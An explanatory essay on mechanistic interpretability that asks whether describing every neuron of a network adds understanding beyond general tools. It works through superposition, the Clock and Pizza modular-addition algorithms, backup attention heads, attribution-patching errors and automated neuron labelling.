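# Does interpreting every component of a neural network add understanding beyond general analysis methods?

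## The question and the parts of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its task well. Because nobody writes the network's inner workings by hand, researchers have to find out afterwards what those numbers compute. They mostly do so by dividing the trained network into small parts and studying what each part does.

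GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, has 307,200 units called neurons. In 2023, a team at OpenAI used a stronger model, GPT-4, to write a short explanation of each one, and released the explanations as a public data set with software for browsing it (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Suppose a tool like this works well, so that anyone can look up a report on any neuron. Is there still a reason to go through all 307,200? At ten minutes each, that would take one person 51,200 hours, or about 25 working years. It could be as pointless as reading a dictionary from cover to cover when one can look words up. Whether it is depends on what the parts are and how they fit together.

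### How a transformer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. A transformer takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. It first replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) from a table that it learned in training. From there on, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay it out, the computation is a long series of additions. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which passes up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream h after layer ℓ is

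h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with one direction for each token in its vocabulary. A closer match gives that token a higher score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

Several attention heads work in parallel to produce the attention output, moving information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of what it extracts from the streams there, and adds the sum to the current stream. For example, a sentence opening with "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", not "do", because "athlete" is singular. But "athlete" is four words before "like", and the plural "managers" comes between them. The model can only predict the verb correctly at "like" if some head has brought over the information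 that the subject is singular.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron has an input vector and an output vector, both fixed once training ends. The neuron measures how well the stream matches its input vector and puts the answer through a simple curved function. The resulting single number is its activation. It then multiplies its output vector by the activation and adds the product to the stream. The whole MLP output is the sum of these contributions:

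MLP(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

where nᵤ is the activation of neuron u and wᵤ is its output vector. So a neuron can only ever push the stream along one fixed line, harder or more gently, which is a large part of why neurons look like natural things to study.

Many recent models complicate this a little. Their neurons have two input vectors, a "gate" and an "in" vector, and Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write the contribution of one such neuron as

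Swish(gate · x) × (in · x) × out

Swish is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns moderately negative ones into small negative ones. The two authors examine a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data is public. Its output vector points nearly along the direction that raises the score of the token "again", and both of its input vectors point nearly the opposite way. If the stream already leans towards "again", both matches are negative, say −1 and −2. Swish(−1) is about −0.27, and −0.27 times −2 is about +0.54, so the neuron adds roughly half of its output vector and makes "again" even more likely. The strongest activations with both signs negative often fall on the word "once", as in "once again".

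But that case accounts for only 17% of the neuron's activations. In 68% of them, the gate match is positive and the other match is negative, so the product is negative and pushes "again" down. Someone looking only at the weights would have expected the two signs to usually agree. Because a neuron's positive and negative activations can have such different effects, some researchers count them as separate units, called neuron poles.

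### Components, mixed meanings and circuits

A component is any unit into which researchers divide a network for study. Some components, such as neurons and attention heads, are part of the architecture. Others, called learned features, are directions that a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, finds when researchers train it on the network's activations.

They do this because neurons often seem to do several things at once. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the standard example of a neuron in an image model that activates on pictures of both cats and cars. A neuron like this, which responds to several seemingly unrelated inputs, is called polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, sets a stricter test. The activation must be large for both concepts, and changing it must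 alter the model's behaviour with respect to both.

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. Bereska and Gavves describe a toy model that researchers at the AI company Anthropic devised in 2022. The model must compress a list of concepts into a shorter list of numbers and then recover them. For example, it can store five concepts in two numbers by giving each concept a direction in the plane, with the directions 72 degrees apart like the points of a regular pentagon. If only concept 1 is active, at strength 1, reading the plane along the five directions gives 1 for concept 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only concept 1, at 0.69. Both stored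 numbers are polysemantic because each varies with several concepts.

The scheme works only if concepts seldom occur together. If two concepts that are not neighbours are both on, they partly cancel. Each reads 0.19, which the subtraction reduces to zero, while the concept between them, which is off, reads 0.62 and comes through at 0.31. Most concepts are rare in most text, which makes the hypothesis plausible for language models, but Barez and colleagues still class it as unproven there. A polysemantic neuron also does not by itself demonstrate superposition. If a network stores one concept as "neuron A plus neuron B" and another as "A minus B", both neurons respond to both concepts, yet there are no more concepts than neurons and nothing needs to overlap.

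Components do little alone, but a set of components and connections can together carry out an identifiable computation, and such a set is called a circuit. For example, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that determine whether Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, uses a singular or plural verb. They ranked neurons by estimated influence on that choice and selected the highest-ranked ones. They then tested the selection by ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's activation to see how the output changes. They held every neuron outside the selection at its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of that preference.

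### Three activities that go by one name

"Interpreting all the neurons" can mean quite different kinds of work. Some people use it to mean running a procedure over every component. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a public website, is a pure example. It records a model's replies to the question "Who are you?" as each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down, with the others left alone. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model was described as someone or something other than an AI. Visitors can look up any neuron by layer and number and read the replies. Building the library didn't require anyone to form a view about any individual neuron.

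Some researchers instead study a few components closely, usually starting from a behaviour or an oddity in the weights. The verb-agreement circuit is one example, and another is a well-known 2022 analysis of how a small model works out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the circuit from that analysis contains more than two dozen attention heads, while a newer method explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (subdivisions of a head). Whatever the size of the circuit, the researchers don't study the rest of the network.

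Gerstner and Schütze did both kinds of work in one project. They ran OLMo-7B over about 20 million tokens and recorded, for every neuron, how often each combination of signs occurred and which 16 texts produced the most extreme values. But their website has pages for only a handful of neurons, including the "again" neuron, because no person could look at every neuron.

The remaining activity is exhaustive interpretation, which means describing what each component does until all are covered. Its product is a catalogue with one description per component. OpenAI's 2023 project generated an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, but most were wrong or too vague to be useful. By OpenAI's own account, the vast majority scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 reached 0.8, the level at which GPT-4 judged that an explanation captured most of what the neuron did when it was most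 active. The project ran a procedure over every component and produced sentences as output, but it did not produce a catalogue. Automation could produce one, but only if the descriptions were accurate.

Confusing these activities leads people to misread evidence. A striking discovery about four neurons supports studying neurons closely, but it doesn't show whether the other 300,000 deserve the same attention. A data set can also cover every neuron without anyone understanding them all.

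### The argument that a catalogue is redundant

The case against exhaustive interpretation needs four premises.

1. A few procedures can run on every component.
2. Those procedures return whatever is worth knowing about a component when someone asks.
3. Nothing worth knowing requires having covered all the components.
4. The effort has better uses.

Premise 1 depends on how uniform a transformer is. Every neuron is a number multiplying a vector, so a program that can ablate one neuron can ablate any of them. The same is true of attribution, which estimates how much each component contributed to a given output, and of automated description of the kind OpenAI tried. These methods are general procedures, meaning that a researcher can apply them in the same way to any component without first knowing what it does.

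Premise 2 is much stronger because of the words "when someone asks". Under it, components are still worth knowing about, but nobody needs to know about them in advance. Gerstner and Schütze sort research on neurons by whether it studies what activates a neuron, how the neuron then affects the output, or the relation between the two. A defender of premise 2 has to hold that general procedures answer all three questions well enough, and that a patient human or AI agent studying the same neuron for an afternoon would find nothing important to add.

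Someone could accept all of that and still want the catalogue because they think the complete set is worth more than its entries taken separately. Premise 3 rules this out. The premise's best-known opponent is Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle in an October 2026 essay, which thezvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*. He thinks each explanation constrains the others, so understanding the whole may be easier than understanding just the parts one cares about. If so, looking components up one at a time would miss the help that a more complete map provides.

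Premises 1 to 3 together imply that a catalogue adds no understanding. Premise 4 supports a weaker conclusion, that whatever the catalogue adds is not worth the resources it takes, and it can be true even if premise 2 or 3 is false. A researcher might think a full survey would teach the field something and still prefer to spend the year on other work. Barez and colleagues list the drawbacks of detailed mechanistic work as computing power, researchers' time, more complicated experiments and slower iteration. The effort required can also change. Once AI systems write the descriptions, work that took a person 25 years can depend on the computing budget instead, so premise 4 is the one whose truth depends most on the date.

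Both sides assume that components have roles that can be described. Without such roles, the procedure in the redundancy argument would have none to return, and exhaustive interpretation would have none to catalogue. Bereska and Gavves point out that if each neuron stood for one concept, fully understanding a network would be no harder than characterising all its neurons and their connections. Polysemantic neurons are the main reason to doubt that it is this simple. Researchers have been debating them afresh since Cammarata's essay, which, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, puts the share of GPT-2 XL neurons with one main meaning at about 70%.

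Premises 2 and 3 also depend heavily on the meaning of "worth knowing". If it covers only what a person needs to predict or change a model's next output, the general procedures have to do little for the premises to be true. They have to do much more if it also covers how the network computes that output and what it would do with inputs nobody has tried.

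## What would count as added understanding

Whether general procedures return everything "worth knowing" about a component depends on what understanding a network lets a person do. People who claim to understand a network usually mean at least one of four abilities, each of which can serve as a test of understanding.

- Prediction: the person can say what the network will output for inputs they have not seen it process.
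- Intervention: the person can say how the output will change if someone alters a particular part of the network, for example by ablating it.
- Compression: the person can replace a long list of facts about the network with a short one from which the rest follow, to a stated accuracy.
- Rebuilding: the person can write a program, or set weights by hand, that goes through the same steps as the trained network, without copying the trained weights.

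Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another. Someone who knows arithmetic can predict every answer a pocket calculator will show without knowing what happens if a wire comes loose. A technician with a log of what each loose wire does could answer that, but a thousand-line log isn't a compressed explanation. An engineer with a good textbook can build a working calculator, but its circuits may look nothing like those in the original.

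Prediction and intervention are also easier tests than they look, because anyone who has the weights can run the network, or ablate a neuron, and read off the result. They become harder when there are too many cases to run. Ablating each neuron of GPT-2 XL takes 307,200 experiments, but ablating each pair takes about 47 billion.

Even a complete record of single ablations can show that components matter for a behaviour without showing what they do. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that after researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the network can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. The change in the output therefore reflects both the loss of the head and the response of the rest of the network. Neuroscientists found the same problem in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region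 disrupts a bird's song at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover.

### Can a catalogue add anything if anyone can regenerate it?

The best conceptual argument for redundancy is about information. Let N be the network's weights, D the texts on which researchers study it, and f a procedure that takes a component and returns a description. The catalogue C is what comes out when f runs on every component in turn. Anyone who has N, D and f can compute C, so in the notation of information theory

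H(C | N, D, f) = 0

where H stands for the uncertainty about C that remains for someone who already has the things to the right of the bar. It is zero however long the catalogue is. On this view, 307,200 neuron descriptions are like a printed table of square roots, which was handy before calculators and contains nothing that a calculator can't produce.

The mathematics is right, but the argument would also make every other insight into the network redundant. Any insight a researcher has ever had into how the network works follows from N, as do the network's answers to every possible question. N itself follows from the training code, the training data and the random numbers used at the start, so by the same argument nobody could learn anything by studying a trained network. Mathematical theorems also follow from axioms, and a program with unlimited time could list them all by working through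 every possible proof, yet people learn something from a proof. H measures what a reasoner with unlimited time would lack, but actual researchers also lack whatever nobody has yet worked out.

This reply shows only that a catalogue could add understanding. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers also derives something that was only derivable before, but all one learns is the product. A good proof shows what a result depends on and often helps with the next one. Whether a catalogue adds understanding depends on whether its entries similarly show what the network's behavior depends on and help explain other behavior.

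Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to measure part of this difference. They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick out the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, then set out to prove how accurate each one was. One valid proof is to try all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, in about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations, but it doesn't explain how the networks work.

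They then examined the model's internals and found that its single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next number down and copies whatever it attends to, which comes close to picking the largest. A proof that relied on some of this knowledge took only about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations and still guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. Proofs that relied on more of it took about 2²¹ (2 million), but the guarantee fell to 70% or less. The weights contain small irregularities that the interpretation doesn't account for, and a proof has to cover the case where these add up in the worst possible way.

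All these proofs start from the same weights, so by the measure H they are equally uninformative. They differ in length and in how much someone had to know to write them. The shortest proofs gave the weakest guarantees about what the network would do.

### One formula for a whole network

The standard example of compression in this field is a network that does modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to take two numbers a and b from 0 to 112 and output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those right but failed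 on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

By then, the network was treating the numbers as angles. Pick a whole number k, which they call a frequency, and give the number a the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Counting from 0 up to 113 then takes one around the circle exactly k times. The network first turns a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles. Its attention and MLP layers then combine these according to two identities from school trigonometry:

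cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The remainder takes care of itself, because an angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero. Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct remainder.

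One frequency isn't enough in practice. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which leaves 17 after subtracting 113. With k = 14, the correct answer 17 scores 1, but the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, because it is eight steps away and eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of 113. The network solves this by adding waves of several frequencies. With k = 35, the answer 25 scores −0.990, which nearly cancels its score at k = 14. The trained network relies on five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they had equal weight, 17 would score 5 and 25 would score about 1.4.

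For each of the 12,769 pairs, the network gives 113 scores, about 1.44 million numbers in all. Nanda and colleagues fitted a sum of five cosines to these scores, with one adjustable weight per frequency, and it accounted for 95% of their variation. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss (the error measure that training is designed to lower) from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. They also tested the formula by removing parts of the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

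That analysis passes on prediction and compression, and on intervention as long as the intervention is on frequencies, but it does less well on rebuilding. According to Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, the 2023 analysis shows what comes out of the MLP layer but not how its neurons produce it. They make a related criticism of a later study in which researchers ran every possible input through such a layer and described the results. Such a description is as long as the function it describes, so it compresses nothing, and the method doesn't work once there are too many inputs to list. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues instead treat the layer as carrying out a numerical integration.

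### What a table of neurons would add

Nanda and colleagues examined the neurons one by one. For 433 of the 512, a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Neuron 0, for instance, has frequency 42, and 44 neurons have frequency 14. A catalogue of this network would have 512 lines, most with a frequency and a few coefficients. It would be quite accurate, because replacing all 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

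Someone who already had the five-frequency formula would learn two things from the catalogue. The first is which neuron has which frequency. The formula is enough to predict what happens if frequency 14 disappears from the scores, but deleting it from the network by removing neurons requires the list of 44 neurons. The second is that 79 neurons don't fit, which nobody could have worked out from the formula.

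Nanda and colleagues took the activations of all 512 neurons and kept only the part along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The loss halved. When they instead removed those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability. So the network can do without anything its neurons, including the 79 misfits, carry outside those directions. They learned this by testing the whole layer, without describing any of the misfits, which is a point in favour of the redundancy argument.

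Nanda and colleagues first present regular waves in the weights as evidence for the formula, and later analyze individual neurons as a check. They used the Fourier transform, a very general method that splits any pattern into waves, but someone had to think of using it. An automated description of neuron 0, based on the inputs that activate it most, would probably have been a list of number pairs with no obvious pattern.

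The researchers also needed the formula to measure how well the network would have done at each stage of training if it had used only the five frequencies. The network gradually came to rely on these frequencies between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised, so the apparently sudden ability had been forming for thousands of passes. This is a clear case of a derived fact working like a theorem, and that fact was the formula, not the list of neurons.

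### The same task, a different algorithm

The formula only partly carries over to other networks that do this task. Nanda and colleagues repeated their training run four times, changing only the random starting point. All four networks used the same trigonometry, but with three or four frequencies instead of five, and a different set each time (40, 44 and 53 in one network). The trigonometry has also turned up in quite different settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in a network that generates images of the answer.

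Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the algorithm itself can differ. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and another with attention fixed at a constant, so that it treated both inputs alike. Both were right on every pair. The one with ordinary attention appeared to use the method above, which they named the Clock, while the other appeared to use a method they named the Pizza.

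The Pizza method can be pictured on an ordinary clock face. It marks two numbers on the rim and finds the point halfway between them, instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of 1 and 5 lies towards 3 o'clock, as does the midpoint of 2 and 4, while the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 6 on a clock, and all three midpoints are on the line from 3 to 9. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only needs to find which line the midpoint is nearest to, or which slice of the pizza it is in. Ordinary neurons can do this easily, whereas the Clock method has to multiply numbers together, which attention is better at.

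The weakness of the Pizza is numbers that face each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. This shows up in the scores:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues analyzed one of the three main circles in the constant-attention network alone, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for 75%. With only that circle, the network got 32.8% of all pairs right and failed completely at particular differences between a and b. With all three, it got 91.4% right. The ordinary-attention network did not depend on the difference in this way.

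A person who assumed the Clock for both networks would therefore predict every answer correctly but be wrong about the effect of removing a circle. Learning a simple rule about architectures would not have fixed the mistake. Zhong and colleagues built transformers with an adjustable setting that ranges from constant to ordinary attention. Low values mostly produced the Pizza and high values the Clock, but the switch came at higher values in wider networks, and some networks in between may have used both.

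Some networks used neither. *Beyond Neural Collapse* describes circular number representations as a regularity across many studies of modular addition, but only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks had them under a strict cut-off. In networks with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%.

Two more recent papers question how deep the difference between Clock and Pizza is. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one general strategy. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates that it can barely tell apart, like 17 and 25 in the example above, and the network picks the candidate that all its frequencies have in common. They also estimate how many frequencies this should take. One version of the estimate is the natural logarithm of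 the modulus, about 4.7 for 113, which is close to the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found. The theory gives the approximate number of frequencies, but finding out which ones a particular network has requires examining that network. Examining individual neurons has also revealed a few whose frequency is half an odd number, which earlier theories had assumed could not happen.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied 703 trained networks, sorted the neurons in each by frequency, and treated each group as a single object. In networks of both types, the inputs to a first-layer group formed the same flat disc, the shape produced by averaging two points on a circle. This was true even of the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both types also responded most strongly when a and b were close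 together, which was supposed to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the scores remain, but on this account they reflect variations on one algorithm. The newer study collected data on every neuron, but its main finding is about groups of neurons. Reading through a catalogue of individual neuron descriptions would have been a poor way to discover it.

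### Parts, organisation and levels

Philosophers of science have spent several decades studying what makes an explanation mechanistic, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply their work to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. A mechanism is usually defined as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. A major benefit of describing a mechanism is that it shows how to change the phenomenon, so the intervention test is one of the main ways to judge a mechanistic explanation.

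By this definition, a catalogue is incomplete in two ways. It lists entities and what they do, but not how they are organised. It also isn't about a particular phenomenon, whereas the search for a mechanism normally starts from one, such as the jump in accuracy during grokking. A catalogue is closer to a parts list than to an explanation, though it can be very useful to someone looking for an explanation.

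The same philosophers reject the idea that one level of description is the true one. A biologist can explain a circuit in terms of nerve cells and then explain a nerve cell in terms of the channels in its membrane, and both explanations are mechanistic. Williams and colleagues argue that we should judge ways of dividing up a network by how well they serve a given purpose. By that standard, the five-frequency formula is no less mechanistic than a table of 512 neurons, and the table can still be useful to someone who wants to edit neurons.

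The neuroscientist David Marr set a stricter standard. He held that fully understanding an information-processing system takes three levels of analysis, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) summarises as the problem the system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical material that carries the procedure out. For the network above, the problem is addition modulo 113 and the procedure is the trigonometry. If the assignment of frequencies to neurons counts as the third level, Marr's standard requires something like the table. But that is debatable, since the physical material of a neural network is the computer chip it runs on, which engineers already understand.

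Hu and colleagues are more concerned with which conclusions each kind of evidence supports. Finding that a neuron activates on certain inputs shows that it carries some information, which the rest of the network may or may not use. An intervention can show that the network uses it. Determining what the neuron does requires interventions that distinguish between competing explanations of its function, and how different functions depend on each other is a further question. Most catalogue entries that describe only what activates a neuron would provide the weakest of these kinds of evidence.

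They also recommend asking what stays the same when the conditions change. In language models, the overall algorithm often survives changes in training or scale while the components that carry it out change. Similarly, all five of Nanda and colleagues' modular addition runs use the same trigonometry but with different frequencies. A catalogue of components mostly records the part that changes. A general theory of how networks add doesn't require one, but anyone who has to edit a particular network needs one, and will need a new one each time the network is retrained from scratch.

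## What the general procedures do and what they miss

Premise 1 of the redundancy argument is that a few procedures can run on every component. Five families of tools come close to making this true. Researchers can overwrite activations and see how the output changes, estimate that change from gradients, have one language model label the neurons of another, train a sparse autoencoder that splits activations into learned features, or train a model that describes a whole activation in words without splitting it up. How much these tools reveal is a separate question, which several teams have tested on cases where they already knew the answer.

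### Ablation and activation patching

To ablate a neuron, a researcher runs the network on a prompt, overwrites the neuron's activation, lets the later layers recompute and compares the new output with the normal one. The main choice is the replacement value. Zero is the simplest, but it can mislead. A neuron whose activation is close to 5 on every text carries almost no information about the text, yet setting it to zero may disrupt every later layer. Replacing the activation with its average over many texts avoids this problem. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose another kind of ablation and argue that it measures importance better than the usual ones. A ranking of components by importance therefore depends partly on the ablation method.

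Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its activation on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher saves one component's activation on "The Louvre is in", inserts it while running the Colosseum prompt, and checks how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Components that only register that the text is English, or that it is about a location, make no difference because both prompts have those properties. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead pick out the components that track the language.

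Patching can go in two directions. Putting activations from the altered prompt into the original one shows which components the behaviour needs. Putting original activations into the altered prompt shows which components are enough to bring the behaviour back. The two directions can give different answers. If an output requires both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough, corrupting only one does nothing, but restoring one brings the output back. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, even in an idealised model, neither measure bounds the other without further assumptions.

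Any result also depends on the prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that treat the two people differently. It misses components that detect that the answer should be a country, although the model can't answer without them. A component that scores zero may do the same job on both prompts.

### Components that cover for each other

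Suppose an output is max(a, b), the larger of two activations, and both are 1. Then

- with both units in place, the output is max(1, 1) = 1
- without a, it is max(0, 1) = 1
- without b, it is max(1, 0) = 1
- without either, it is max(0, 0) = 0

Ablating every unit one at a time gives a and b a score of zero, the same as a unit with no connection to the output, even though the output depends entirely on a and b.

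Patching in the other direction would catch this, because starting from a = b = 0 and restoring a alone returns the output to 1. But that check can fail too when there is a third unit. Let the output be min(max(a, b), c), with all three activations at 1. Removing a or b alone changes nothing, and starting from zeros, restoring either one alone gives min(1, 0) = 0. Both units therefore score zero in both directions, although removing them together takes the output from 1 to 0. Finding them requires changing at least two units at once, and even GPT-2 XL has billions of pairs of neurons. If any one of three units were enough to produce the output, removing any pair would also change nothing.

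A 2022 analysis of GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, identified a circuit that works out who receives something in a sentence. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model prefers "Mary" to "John" by a margin of 2.57 in its raw scores. Three attention heads contribute much of the signal for "Mary" in the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. It also reports that ablating the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

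They also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant unit, so no score that uses only those measurements from the intact model can distinguish the two. To find such backups, they ablate every candidate twice, once in the normal model and once after removing a chosen set of components, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. In the max example, the effect of ablating b rises from 0 to 1 once a is removed, while the effect of ablating an irrelevant unit stays at 0.

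On GPT-2 small, this method ranked a true backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that looked only at the intact model did so 67% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, so the result depends on removing the right heads, which the researcher has to specify. In the min example, the researcher has no reason to start with either a or b.

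Perfect redundancy is an extreme case, though. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups usually make up for only part of the loss, about 70% in one well-known study, so removing the original component still has a visible effect. Some apparent backups may not be backups. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), part of the compensation comes from heads that already push against the answer in the intact model. Suppose one head adds 3 to the correct name's score and another subtracts half of whatever the first one added, leaving 1.5. Removing the first head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 1.5 instead of 3, which looks like a backup compensating even though no new head became active.

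### Estimating every effect at once

Gradient attribution, also known as attribution patching, avoids a separate run for every component by estimating all the effects together. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an activation moves slightly, and a single backward pass through the network, the calculation that training also uses, gives the gradient for every activation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) sets out the true effect and the estimate:

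true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

Here M is a score computed from the output, such as how much more likely the model makes "Rome" than "Paris". The component's activation is a, and δ is the change that patching would make to a. For ablation to zero, δ is −a.

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate as the activation changes. If the output is M(a) = a² and the activation goes from 3 to 0, the true effect is −9. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate is 6 × (−3) = −18, twice the true effect. Most of the error in real models comes from this kind of curvature. *When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes a correction that takes one more calculation. In the example, the correction is +9, which makes the estimate exact.

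How much the errors matter depends on how the estimates are used. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for the connections between components. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large on average. The method still outperformed an earlier automated search for circuits, so a rough ranking can be good enough for finding candidate connections.

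Other errors hide components instead of exaggerating them. An attention head turns its scores into weights with a function that flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first has a score 7 higher than the second, which gives it a weight of 0.999. The gradient there is about 0.0009. If patching lowers the difference by 14, the estimated change in the weight is about −0.013, but the true change is −0.998. *AtP* (2024) reports many missed components of this kind. It fixes this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and approximating only the rest of the network.

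The errors are also concentrated in a few components. On GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error, so measuring a few components exactly removes most of it. Exact measurement doesn't help with redundancy, because the measured effect is zero. If the output is min(a + b, 1) and both activations are 1, neither a small change nor removing one unit completely affects the output, so gradients and single ablations both wrongly indicate that neither unit matters.

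### A label for every neuron

Ablation and attribution return numbers, but researchers need descriptions to build a catalogue. OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2 XL introduced a three-step method for producing them, which most later work has adapted.

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts of text in which each token comes with the neuron's activation, on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
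2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. Given only the explanation and some other text, it predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real ones a:

score = cov(s, a) / (σₛ σₐ)

where cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two vary together, and σ is the standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The average score over all the neurons was 0.151. Scores were lower in deeper layers, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes. OpenAI could raise them by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its explanations, but people still wrote better ones. The project is now more than three years old, and researchers using stronger models have since put the share of readable neurons much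 higher.

Even with a better explainer, the method would describe only which inputs activate a neuron. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops could be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences, and the explanation would be the same in both cases.

In October 2024, the research organisation Transluce did the same for a larger, more modern model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) describes how the team labelled all 458,752 of its neurons, with one description for positive activations and another for negative ones. They searched a million chat transcripts and 10 billion tokens of web text for the excerpts that produced the most extreme activations. A version of GPT-4o-mini that the team had trained for the task then wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each sign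 of each neuron's activation. A simulator scored the candidates on new excerpts, and the team kept the best one.

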